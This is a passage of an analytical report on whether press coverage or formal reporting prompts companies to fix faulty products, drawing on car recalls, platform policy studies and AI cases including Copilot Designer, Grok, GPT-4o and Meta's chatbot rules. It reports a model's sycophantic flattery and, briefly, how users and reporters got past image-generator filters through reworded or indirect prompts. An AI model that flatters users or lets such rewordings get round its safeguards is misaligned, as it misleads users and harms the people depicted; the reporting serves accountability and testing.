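A study by Mengesha and colleagues suggests how much the logs could add. They searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, apparently because some of them summarised many conversations. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about the number of users affected, so a single figure from a company's own records can account for more cases than years of news reports about individual victims.

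Existing public records don't fill the gap. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how many notices of illegal content they receive and how many actions they take. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses such figures from one provider, but the figures don't link each action to the notice that prompted it, and several users may have reported the same incident. Company filings don't fill the gap either. Allmendinger and colleagues could examine only companies registered with the US securities regulator. This excluded OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

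The study of logs would be hard to arrange because companies would worry about lawsuits and bad publicity, but it would not be technically demanding. Arora and colleagues did a similar study of software flaws using CERT/CC's records.

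## Whether coverage causes the fix: platforms and product recalls

Researchers can't yet study AI companies' logs, but companies in some other industries have to make certain changes in public. Social media platforms publish their rules, and carmakers in the United States must notify NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, when they recall vehicles. These changes leave dated records that researchers can compare with news coverage. However, severe faults attract both reporters and engineers, so a fix that follows coverage may not have been caused by it.

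Suppose, using invented figures, that the press covers 80 of 100 severe faults and 20 of 100 mild ones. Companies fix 60% of the severe faults and 10% of the mild ones, regardless of coverage.

| | Covered | Covered and fixed | Not covered | Not covered but fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe faults | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Mild faults | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 |

Companies might fix 50% of covered faults and 20% of the rest only because the covered faults are more severe. Comparing equally severe faults would then show that coverage made no difference, but records seldom include how serious the company thought a fault was at the time. Researchers therefore rely on the order of events or look for an instrumental variable, as Dyck and colleagues did with the Hermitage Fund's shareholdings in Russia.

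### Changes to platform rules

A team based mainly at the University of Zurich compared news about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with changes to the platforms' rules. The researchers searched 26 British and American news outlets from January 2005 to January 2021 and kept 19,560 articles that named a platform in the headline and covered it as a company. A language model classified about a third of these as negative. The researchers also identified 252 substantial changes to terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines in an archive of the platforms' public documents. Facebook made 126, Twitter 90 and YouTube 36.

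They used a survival model for recurring events, which produces hazard ratios like the one for software patches. The clock restarts at zero after each policy change. The running count of negative articles also resets then, on the theory that a change relieves the pressure. The model allows a week for the platform to react.

Each extra unit of negative coverage multiplied the chance of a policy change by 1.06. If a unit is one article, and Facebook has a 10% chance of changing a policy in a given week, ten more critical articles would raise that chance to about 18%. The effect was strongest in the first three months after the previous change and lasted until about week 32. After that, more coverage seemed to make a change less likely, though the later estimates are imprecise.

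Regulatory pressure had a hazard ratio of 0.87, so more of it went with fewer policy changes. The researchers measured this pressure by counting news articles that mentioned official action, so the ratio compares one kind of news with another and leaves out anything regulators told the platforms in private. It is therefore weak evidence that platforms respond to the press but not to regulators. A critical article about a government lawsuit counts towards negative coverage (1.06), regulatory pressure (0.87) and total coverage (0.98). If each ratio is per article, multiplying them gives about 0.90, so the article would, oddly, make a policy change slightly less likely. This may be because lawyers advise platforms not to rewrite their rules during a dispute.

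A change in policy text also doesn't show that a harm was repaired. The researchers counted changes without examining their content. If the maker of the homework chatbot responded to the newspaper by adding a line to its terms telling children not to ask about diets, that would count as a change, though the chatbot would answer as before. If a platform started to enforce an old rule properly, that would repair something but wouldn't be counted, because the text would stay the same. Facebook also revised one of these documents about every 40 days on average, so some policy change would have followed almost any scandal within a few weeks.

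The Zurich team does not claim that coverage caused the changes, because its study was observational, but it did test two other explanations. Platforms changed their policies less often when total coverage was high or when competitors had just changed theirs, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were reacting to new events rather than to criticism. Negative coverage also didn't increase in the four weeks after a policy change, so the changes probably didn't provoke the criticism. Neither test accounts for severity, since two events can get the same amount of coverage and reveal very different faults.

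A smaller result is that articles criticising a platform's policies had no more effect than other negative articles. If companies responded mainly because they learned from coverage which rules were failing, articles about those rules should have had more effect. The result fits better with platforms being concerned about their reputation in general, which would also explain why a platform might settle for a visible change that fixes little.

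### News stories and voluntary car recalls

A recall is closer to a repair than a new policy is, because the carmaker has to offer owners a remedy. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Shi, 2022) followed 22 car brands in the United States month by month from June 2009 to December 2020. The brands made 2,501 recalls, 2,122 of them voluntary, meaning NHTSA had not opened an investigation first.

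When monthly news stories about a brand's safety rose from one to nine, the brand voluntarily recalled more vehicles the following month. Relative to the brand's sales, the increase was 75% of the average monthly level. The same rise in coverage was associated with more recalls when the stories were strongly negative and fewer when they were not. Brands that reviewers rated highly responded somewhat less.

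Coverage had no detectable effect on the 379 recalls that came after NHTSA had opened an investigation. Astvansh and colleagues expected this because managers have less choice by then. Coverage also had no detectable effect on voluntary recalls for minor faults, such as an error in the owner's manual. Both groups are small, though, and the estimate for recalls after an investigation is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

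To separate the effect of news from the effect of the defects, the researchers used news about other brands as an instrument. They counted reports of environmental, social and governance scandals at brands from the same region and market segment. A scandal at one German luxury brand may lead reporters to look harder at the others, without making the others' cars more defective.

The instrument fails if trouble at one brand prompts another to recall cars for reasons unrelated to the press. This is a real danger because carmakers share suppliers. When one brand finds that its airbags can injure people, other brands that bought the same airbags will check theirs, even without press coverage.

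A second method, which corrects for hidden causes by using the lopsided distribution of news coverage instead of an instrument, gives a much smaller effect. The effect of each additional story falls from 0.229 to 0.044 on the researchers' scale, so going from one story to nine adds about 14% of the average level of recalls instead of 75%. Astvansh and colleagues present this as confirmation because the effect is still positive and statistically significant. The result supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

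The result came from stories mainly about recalls and defects, while stories about emissions or lawsuits had no detectable effect. Carmakers often extend a recall from one model to others, so some of the recalls that followed coverage may have been later stages of the recall the press was covering rather than responses to the coverage.

### The opposite result from similar data

Two of the same researchers later found that critical news was associated with fewer recalls (Astvansh and Wang, 2024, *The dynamic interdependencies among the negativity and the positivity in news*). They studied the same 22 brands from June 2009 to June 2015, using 19,812 news articles and 164,944 Twitter posts. They estimated how each month's recalls, news tone and Twitter tone were related to all three in the next month.

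A 1% increase in negative language in the news went with 0.55% fewer vehicles recalled the following month. The same increase in drivers' and other users' posts went with 0.51% more. The two papers can be set side by side:

| | Voluntary recalls, 2009–2020 | All recalls, 2009–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| More news stories | More recalls | Fewer recalls |
| More negative news | Strengthens the effect of more stories | Fewer recalls |
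| More positive news | No detectable difference | More recalls |
| How the researchers measured tone | Language model trained on business news | Share of emotional words |

Astvansh and Wang suggest that managers criticized in the press avoid recalls for fear of more criticism, whereas users' posts help engineers find the defect. Regulators and lawyers also read such posts to judge whether a company ignored warnings. This is plausible, and would mean that public complaints can help bring about recalls in ways that news stories can't. But the association between users' posts and recalls lasted only a month, while the one for negative news lasted about six.

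Differences in measurement could also explain much of the disagreement. An unemotional report of brake failures may worry a manager more than an angry column, even though it contains fewer emotional words. Months with no news seem to score zero for both positive and negative language, so the scores partly reflect whether the press covered the brand at all. The later paper also reports associations rather than causal effects.

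Researchers studying the same brands over overlapping years can therefore estimate either a positive or a negative effect of coverage. The earlier paper tries harder to isolate the effect of news, so it deserves somewhat more weight, but its 75% figure is not a reliable basis for predicting how an AI company would respond to an article.

### Complaints, severity and the wait for a recall

Jia (2024), in *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*, a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, matched drivers' formal complaints to NHTSA with 991 recalls between 1993 and 2019. The recall came an average of 1,096 days, or about three years, after the first complaint.

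Recalls came sooner when complaints closely resembled the defect described in the eventual recall notice. Jia estimates a difference of 802 days between complaints identical to the notice and complaints with no resemblance to it. For a more typical difference in resemblance, one standard deviation, the recall came about 111 days sooner. The relationship was stronger for older cars. Jia attributes this to makers catching many faults in new models through their own quality checks and depending more on drivers to find faults in old ones.

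This supports the case for better reporting forms, because drivers who can describe a fault in the engineers' terms seem to get a faster response. However, the measure crudely compares strings of letters, so "my car died on the motorway" would score low against "the ignition switch may move out of position", even if both describe the same fault.

Defects one standard deviation more severe took roughly 70 to 80 days longer to recall. Jia notes that Eilert and colleagues had found the same pattern in a study of 381 investigations of car defects. The suggested reason is that companies facing a serious problem take time to work out internally who is responsible. A recall for a deadly defect is also an admission that lawyers can use against the company.

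If severe faults do take longer to fix, the bias for recalls runs in the opposite direction from the bias in the invented table of 200 faults. Journalists would be covering the defects that companies were slowest to repair, so a simple comparison would make coverage look less effective than it is. But Jia's severity score includes complaints, crashes, injuries and deaths before the recall. These add up while a defect stays on the road, so a slow recall can raise the severity score, even if severity also slows recalls.

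Well-known companies were slower too. Each additional 1,000 media mentions of a company in the previous year was associated with a wait 17 to 19 days longer. Jia reads this as a sign that prominent companies delay recalls to avoid bad publicity. But the count includes coverage of any kind, such as sales figures and new models, so it is weak evidence of how reporting on a particular defect affects the wait.

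Recalls demanded by the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, came about 96 to 174 days sooner than recalls that manufacturers began themselves. This favours formal reporting to an authority with enforcement powers, though NHTSA probably intervenes where the evidence is already strong.

All 991 cases ended in a recall, so the thesis can't show how often drivers complained about a real defect that didn't lead to one. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) point out that research using the regulator's investigations has also looked only at those that led to recalls. This selection bias leaves out cases where formal reporting failed. The AI incident databases have a similar bias, but the cases they miss are the ones where formal reporting succeeded.

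### When the recall itself is the news

A manager may have a reason to fix a hidden fault early, for fear that a reporter will discover it, but also a reason to wait, for fear of news coverage of the recall itself.

Mao, Dong and Lee, in *Before It's Too Late*, modelled the second fear. In their model, a manufacturer that cares only about profit notices a possible defect, decides how hard to investigate it and then chooses when to recall the product. The manufacturer is more likely to consider a delay if it notices the defect early, if coverage of the recall would hurt sales badly, and if its profit on each sale is high compared with the cost of the recall. Data from the car industry supported the model's predictions.

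A cheap repair can make delay more attractive, as an invented example shows. A company has sold 50,000 baby monitors with a faulty battery. It expects to sell 10,000 a month for another year and makes $100 profit on each. News of a recall would halve its sales from then on. The table adds repair costs to lost profit and leaves out fines and injury claims.

| Cost of each repair | Total cost of recalling now | Total cost of recalling in ten months |
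|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6m | $1m |
| $20 | $7m | $4m |
| $60 | $9m | $10m |

At $20 a repair, the company saves $3 million by waiting, while another 100,000 families buy a faulty monitor. If each repair cost $60, it would recall at once, because the number of monitors to repair triples during the delay. It would also recall at once at $20 a repair if the recall made no news, because the repairs would cost $1 million now and $3 million later.

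If each repair costs $20, a fine or expected injury costs of more than $3 million would remove the company's incentive to delay a recall. A good chance that a reporter would find the fault during the delay might also remove it, if exposure cost the company more than announcing the fault itself. Mao and colleagues also find that a company that plans to delay a recall puts less effort into investigating, because it gains little from learning sooner that one is needed. Regulators who look only at the time between confirming a defect and recalling the product would miss the delay caused by slower investigation.

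Companies can also reduce the attention a recall gets by announcing it soon after a competitor's. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) analysed 3,117 US car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with 7.6 more recalls after the first. The first company's share price fell by as much as 67% more than those of the companies that followed. For example, if a later recall cost a company $60 million in market value, going first might have cost it $100 million.

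That many recalls over 48 years is one every five or six days, so some would fall close together by chance. To detect bunching beyond the ordinary rate, the researchers used a model in which each recall temporarily raises the rate of further recalls. The results are good evidence that recalls come in bunches, but weaker evidence that managers were holding them back, because shared suppliers or a regulator examining several brands at once could produce the same pattern. The results also weaken the instrument in the study of voluntary recalls, which is valid only if trouble at one brand affects another's recalls through the news alone.

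The share prices at least show that companies had a motive to wait. *Recall campaign timing* likewise found that recalling later than competitors helped a company, though the benefit shrank as the delay grew. In a university announcement, *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021), Kaitlin Wowak, one of Mukherjee's co-authors, argues that NHTSA should make companies state when they became aware of a defect, as the US Food and Drug Administration does. A company could still wait for a competitor to recall first, but there would be a record of the delay.

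Even a regulator's publicity can encourage concealment. NHTSA announces its investigations when they begin, whereas its British counterpart normally says nothing until it has confirmed a defect. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) models a manufacturer that privately suspects a defect and must decide whether to report it. In the model, both policies give the manufacturer a reason to hide a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm. Only the American policy gives it a reason to hide one that might do serious harm but may well not exist, because reporting the suspicion would reduce its sales during the investigation even if the suspicion proved wrong.

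Cho and colleagues note that the best-known cover-ups came to light in the United States rather than Britain. In one, General Motors knew of a faulty ignition switch as early as 2004 but did not recall the cars until 2014, and investigators eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths. The comparison between the two countries is weak evidence, because a British cover-up that nobody discovered would not be counted. Even in the model, announcing investigations does more good than harm when a defect is likely, very dangerous and expensive to recall.

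### Firestone tyres, 2000

The US regulator, NHTSA, had known about some Firestone tyre failures for well over a year before a television station made them a public issue. In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, reported 21 failures to the agency, many of them on Ford Explorers. NHTSA did not open an investigation. In August 1999 Ford began replacing Firestone tyres on its vehicles in Saudi Arabia without telling NHTSA.

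On 7 February 2000 KHOU, a television station in Houston, reported on fatal crashes in which the tread had peeled off Firestone tyres. More drivers then came forward. NHTSA opened an investigation on 2 May, 85 days after the broadcast, and Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres on 9 August, 99 days after that. About 6.5 million of the recalled tyres were still on the road.

The broadcast probably started the process that led to the recall, since the agency had done little with Boyden's message for about 19 months. But the recall came only after a formal investigation had begun and Ford's analysts had used Firestone's records of damage claims to work out which tyres were failing most. Reporters could show that people were dying when the tread came off, but they did not have those records.

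Congress responded with a law that improved formal reporting by requiring manufacturers to send NHTSA data on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and consumer complaints. Cho and colleagues' account of the General Motors case shows the limits of such reporting. NHTSA considered investigating the ignition switch in 2007 and 2010, but saw no clear trend either time.

### The Rock 'n Play sleeper, 2019

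The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, often has information that parents don't. By law, it generally has to give a manufacturer a chance to object before publishing information that identifies the manufacturer's product. *Hazardous Waits*, Lincoln's report for the campaign group Public Citizen, found that the agency typically took nearly seven months to warn the public after learning of a dangerous product. Companies it fined for reporting late had waited an average of 993 days, though these were presumably among the worst cases.

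Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a sloping sleeper for babies, in 2009. On 5 April 2019 the company and the CPSC warned parents to stop using it once a baby reached three months or could roll over, and cited ten deaths since 2015. On 8 April the magazine *Consumer Reports* linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths. The American Academy of Pediatrics called for a recall the next day, and on 12 April Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers.

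The recall came four days after the article, much faster than the six months Firestone took after the broadcast. But the magazine had used incident data that the CPSC had released to it by mistake, with product names left in. The formal system had therefore collected the evidence, and publication led to its use. The magazine had also reportedly approached the agency and the company before the warning of 5 April. If so, the warning may have been a response to the press, even though it came three days before the article.

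The warning was a form of containment, because it told parents how to avoid some of the danger and left the sleeper on sale. The recall went further but did not reach everyone. In January 2023 the CPSC announced the recall again and said at least eight more babies had died in the sleepers since 2019.

Both histories show that a regulator can hold reports of deaths for a long time without getting the product withdrawn, and that an article can end the delay. They can't show how often a regulator's files lead to a recall without help from the press, since both are well known partly because journalists played a large part in them.

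### Fixing a product remotely

An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can block a topic or return to an earlier version of the model for every user within hours, without having to find the product in people's homes. Retraining the model may take months, but users then get the new version without doing anything. The eight deaths after the Rock 'n Play recall have no close parallel in a service like this, but they do in models that people download, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone delete the old one.

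In Mao and colleagues' model, fear of press coverage can make a company delay even a repair that costs nothing. The top row of the baby monitor table shows a delay of ten months. A carmaker can't avoid that coverage because it has to notify the regulator and the owners, but an AI company often can by changing the model without announcing it. Fear of the press is therefore more likely to make an AI company hide a remote fix than delay it.

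A secret fix still protects future users, which is an advantage over a delayed recall, but it does nothing for people who have already relied on the faulty version. Owners learn from a recall notice that they have been at risk. If the homework chatbot's maker quietly retrained its model, other parents would not learn that their children might already be following dangerous dieting advice.

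## How fast and how lasting the fixes were in AI and platform cases

AI companies sometimes change a faulty product within a day or two of a news story about it. But in several well-known cases, people who retested the product later found much the same harm. The table below gives the main dates for ten cases. Because these are only known cases and not a representative sample, they can't show how often companies fix faults or which route usually works.

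| Case | Earlier private or official notice | Press published | First change | Wait after publication | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook adverts that excluded ethnic groups | None known | 28 October 2016 | Promise on 11 November, new system in February 2017 | 14 days, then 103 | Failed, November 2017 |
| Errors in face-analysis products | Researchers sent companies the results | February 2018 | New versions during 2018 | Months | Much lower error rates, August 2018 |
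| Celebrity nudes made with Microsoft Designer | Related warning, December 2023 | Late January 2024 | Stronger filters by 29 January | Under a week | None known |
| Harmful images from Copilot Designer | Engineer's internal post, 14 February 2024 | 6 March 2024 | Blocked prompts by 8 March | 2 days | Failed within days |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Users' complaints from 25 April 2025 | Same few days | New instructions on 27 April, withdrawal from 28 April | 2 days after release | OpenAI restored the old version |
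| ChatGPT conversations in search results | None known | 30 July 2025 | Feature removed on 31 July | 1 day | Feature gone, old links lingered |
| Meta's chatbot rules on children | Reuters' questions, early August 2025 | 14 August 2025 | Passages deleted before the article | None | None known for the rules |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | School district's reports, autumn 2025 | September 2025 | Software update by 17 November | About 8 weeks | Failed, November 2025 onwards |
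| Sexualised images made with Grok | Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 | Early January 2026 | Limits on 9 and 14 January | About 1 and 2 weeks | Failed, January and June 2026 |
| Gap in X's age checks | Ofcom's investigation, 2026 | None known beforehand | New checks by 14 October 2026 | Does not apply | Ofcom still monitoring |

### A warning inside Microsoft

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent three months reporting problems with the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, before the press covered them. In early December 2023 he found what he believed was a way round some of the guardrails on DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model that Copilot Designer used. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), a set of letters to officials and Microsoft's board, he says that Microsoft told him to report the flaw to OpenAI himself, and that he did.

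On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn saying that the flaw was still there and urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers, through his manager, demanded that he delete it. He did and, by his account, never got an explanation. OpenAI later said that it had investigated his report on 1 December and found that the technique did not get past its safety systems. The dispute makes it hard to say whether the flaw existed and, if it did, how long it went unfixed.

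Jones's later complaints listed the prompts he used. On 14 February 2024 he wrote on an internal forum that the words "car accident" had produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. Copilot Designer also drew teenagers with assault rifles on request, and "pro choice" led to images he found alarming. More than 70,000 people viewed the post. Jones also met the managers responsible for the product. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw it, and when the company refused, he suggested two much easier steps, a warning inside the product and an adult rating for the Android app instead of "E for Everyone", but Microsoft took neither.

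On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Fortune (2024) and others covered the letters. By 8 March the tool was blocking "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", and refusing to draw children with assault rifles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Microsoft had not made these changes in the 21 days it had the internal post, but made them within two days of the coverage.

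This is fairly good evidence that going public prompted the change. It is weaker evidence for the press in particular, because the FTC and the board got their letters on the same day. The FTC could hardly have acted in two days, but a company may act early when it knows a regulator has a complaint.

The blocks were easy to get round. The news channel CNBC found that the prompt "automobile accident" still produced images of women in lacy clothing on top of wrecked cars. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* describes a test in which the tool refused the same two words but complied when they were put in a polite question. Microsoft seems to have blocked particular wordings that Jones and the reporters had publicised, without changing the model's underlying behaviour.

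Jones told the Associated Press that the core problem lay in DALL·E, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the faults he had found in Copilot Designer (ABC 17 News, *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*). Only OpenAI could retrain the model, but Microsoft could presumably have contained the faults better by copying those safeguards.

The case is weaker evidence about formal reporting than it seems, because Microsoft hardly had a formal channel for this kind of fault. Jones describes an email address that reached five employees, with no tracking numbers or expected response dates for people who wrote to it. A senior manager on Copilot Designer told him that the product team did not receive the reports sent there about the product. Jones had expected something like the company's system for reporting security flaws, which he considered very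 good. This is one employee's account of a dispute with his employer, but the blocked prompts match the ones he had reported.

A second Microsoft case overlapped with this one. In late January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, and the news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram channel and the forum 4chan, where people were using Microsoft's Designer tool. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that Microsoft then added protections, and SiliconANGLE (2024) had reported the change by 29 January, within a week of the original story. Jones wrote to members of Congress the next day that this was the sort of abuse he had warned about. His warning had been more general, but the story showed exactly which group was misusing the tool and how. A private report with the same details might also have worked, though it would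 not have drawn comment from the White House, as this case did.

### ChatGPT conversations on Google

OpenAI reversed a decision about ChatGPT in roughly a day. Users sharing a conversation by link could tick a box marked "Make this chat discoverable", and smaller, paler text underneath explained that the chat might then appear in search results. On 30 July 2025 the magazine *Fast Company* reported that it had found thousands of these conversations on Google, some with highly personal details. Most accounts put the number at about 4,500, while CPO Magazine gives more than 100,000.

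OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear", according to a news article that David (2025) discusses in the mailing-list post *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*. On 31 July, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the feature because it gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

This is one of the clearer examples of publicity changing a company's mind, because OpenAI knew how its feature worked and defended keeping it when first asked. OpenAI may also have learned from the article how many people had misread the box, as it would from a good bug report. Morris (2025) also mentions a growing number of user complaints, so *Fast Company* was not the only source of pressure.

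The fix also came close to addressing the root cause. The fault was a single optional feature, so removing it stopped anyone else from making the same mistake. It did less for people who had already made it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search* reports that OpenAI was still working to remove existing links from search results after it had disabled the feature, and it could do nothing about copies that strangers had already saved.

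Wide publicity about the OpenAI case was not enough to keep conversations with a competitor's chatbot, xAI's Grok, out of Google. Fortune (2025) reported on 22 August that Grok conversations had turned up there too. By then, the technology press had been covering the OpenAI story widely for three weeks. A confidential report to OpenAI alone would have given xAI even less chance to learn from the case.

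### Meta's rules on children

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had deleted those passages after Reuters asked about them earlier that month, before the report was published.

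As with the homework chatbot, the change came after a journalist asked questions and before the article was published. Few companies admit that such questions prompted a change, so other fixes of this kind probably appear in the records under a different cause.

Deleting a passage does not change how a chatbot behaves unless the company also retrains or restricts it. On 29 August Meta said it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance. It called these changes temporary while it worked on more lasting ones. By then senators and state attorneys general had also demanded answers, so the training changes can't be credited to Reuters alone.

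This was also Meta's second round of bad publicity that year. In April the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to children, and Meta had added some restrictions. The written rules permitting romantic talk stayed in place until August. The April story seems to have led Meta to contain the behaviour it described, but not to revise the policy behind it. The people who made the fix may not have known what the policy said.

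### Sexualised images made with Grok

The Grok case is the most useful of the ten because several regulators were involved and outsiders checked the result more than once. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network in the same group as xAI, discovered that they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. According to Computer Weekly, the group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", mostly women and some of them children.

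Grok posted the pictures publicly, in reply to public requests, so nobody had to investigate to find them. Musk first responded by laughing at them, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. xAI announced its limits around the same dates:

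- On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still made pictures for anyone, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted.
- On 14 January it said that the Grok account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers (Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)).

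The first change came four days after Ofcom contacted X, and the second came two days after the formal investigation opened. Press coverage was intense throughout and had prompted Ofcom to make contact, so the dates can't separate the effect of the coverage from that of Ofcom's actions. X also announced further restrictions in places where such content is illegal, which suggests that the law played a part, since a company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to base restrictions on where the content is illegal.

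Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine of its journalists tested Grok after the curbs were introduced. They gave it clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexual or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the person pictured had not consented, and sometimes that the person was shy or had survived abuse. The longer text in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results.

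| Dates of test | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January 2026 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January 2026 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The drop between the two rounds is weak evidence of improvement. With so few prompts, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten if Grok had not changed. Some of the prompts also differed between rounds. xAI would not say whether it had changed anything, and its reply to Reuters was "Legacy Media Lies".

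The same reporters found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing the images in large numbers, but that the private chatbot was still producing them. xAI's promise of 14 January was narrow. It covered only the account on X, so these results don't show that the company broke it. Reuters also did not ask for full nudity, and some of the pictures may have been legal.

xAI could have done more at once if it had wanted to. Reuters put the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. It is hard to see a technical obstacle that only xAI faced.

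Only the publicly visible harm stopped, and this was roughly the harm that Ofcom could reach. British law covers images that users share with one another on a platform like X, but Ofcom explained in February that it could not investigate illegal images that someone made alone with the standalone chatbot. The press and Ofcom were both looking at X, and xAI tightened the controls there. A person whose colleague privately made a degrading picture of her got very little help from the press or Ofcom.

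Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* magazine found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women, including a member of Congress, still available on Grok's website. Users were getting past the limits by describing scenes indirectly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that some of the material disappeared after *Wired* asked about it. The magazine therefore got particular images removed, and newspapers had got the feature restricted five months earlier, but it is doubtful whether either changed the underlying system much. Canada's privacy commissioner, in provisional findings, had seen no evidence yet that the new limits worked.

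### What the regulators had on file

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess each year how their services might cause harm. X had already reported its risks to the European Commission, as it was legally required to. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three published reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X discussed child sexual abuse material, judged that it had the risk under control and classed the risk as low.

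Vergnolle argues that Grok was legally part of X's service, or at least a related system, and should have been covered in the reports. If she is right, formal reporting failed because the company chose what to report on, and more technical detail would not have fixed that. She also cites a *Washington Post* story that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small might well not have written a good risk assessment even if asked.

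Official action has been slow since then. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 and had not reached a decision by 3 December, more than ten months later. Ofcom's investigation entered its decision phase only in October. Oregon and Virginia sued in November over the same images, alleging that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. The company has not yet answered the allegation in court.

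Slow investigations may still have an effect before they end. In May SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, some of them about Grok. That is a large sum for a manager to weigh, and most of it probably has more to do with courts and regulators than with embarrassment. But the expected cost had not kept the images off the website by June.

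### A case that points the other way

The same Ofcom investigation produced a fix that the press does not seem to have asked for. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Ofcom found that some people who had not verified their age could see pornography on X. X changed its systems to block it for under-18s and unverified users. Ofcom then dropped the issue from its investigation but continues to monitor the age checks.

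This is what supporters of formal reporting would expect. An official body with legal powers examined a system closely and found a gap, and the company closed it. A reporter might have noticed that one account could see pornography, but would have had more trouble showing that the checks were inconsistent across the platform.

X also agreed targets with Ofcom for reviewing users' reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. According to its own report, X met them in its first quarter. Ofcom remained worried about how X handled the material. A platform can review reports faster and still make bad decisions about them.

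Neither result can be credited to quiet regulation alone. Ofcom opened the investigation because of news about Grok, so without that publicity it might not have examined X's age checks when it did. Ofcom also works partly in public, and X knew that a finding against it would make headlines.

In a smaller and clearer case, Ofcom (2026) fined the operator of a pornography site £700,000 in September 2026 for having no age checks, plus £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information, and the site introduced checks. A pornography site has little good reputation to lose, so a critical article would probably have achieved nothing, whereas a fine could. The case did not involve AI, but some obscure AI services are much the same, including the "nudification" apps that the EU banned in December 2026.

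### Fixes that began with users or a school district

Some faults become known to the company and the public at the same time. When OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, users began posting examples almost immediately. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its monitoring and users' feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

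Within four days of release, OpenAI contained the problem and then removed the faulty version. Journalists had little to do with this, since they were mostly reporting what users had already told OpenAI. The harm also irritated the company's own paying customers, and undoing an update is one of the easiest repairs.

Before release, OpenAI had a private warning from some of its expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the model anyway because its quantitative tests looked good and the users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later said it would treat such concerns as a reason to hold back a release, which would prevent problems rather than repair them.

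In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing to let children off. A video reached the local news, and NHTSA cited the media report when it opened an investigation in October. Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, was recording similar violations and reporting them to Waymo.

Waymo updated its software by 17 November, about eight weeks after the Atlanta incident. The district counted 19 violations that autumn and said five came in November after Waymo had told it about software changes meant to solve the problem. It asked the company to stop driving near schools when buses were loading, and Waymo declined. In December Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It had already replaced the recalled software, so the recall mainly put the fault and the remedy on the public record. The district continued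 to report violations, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

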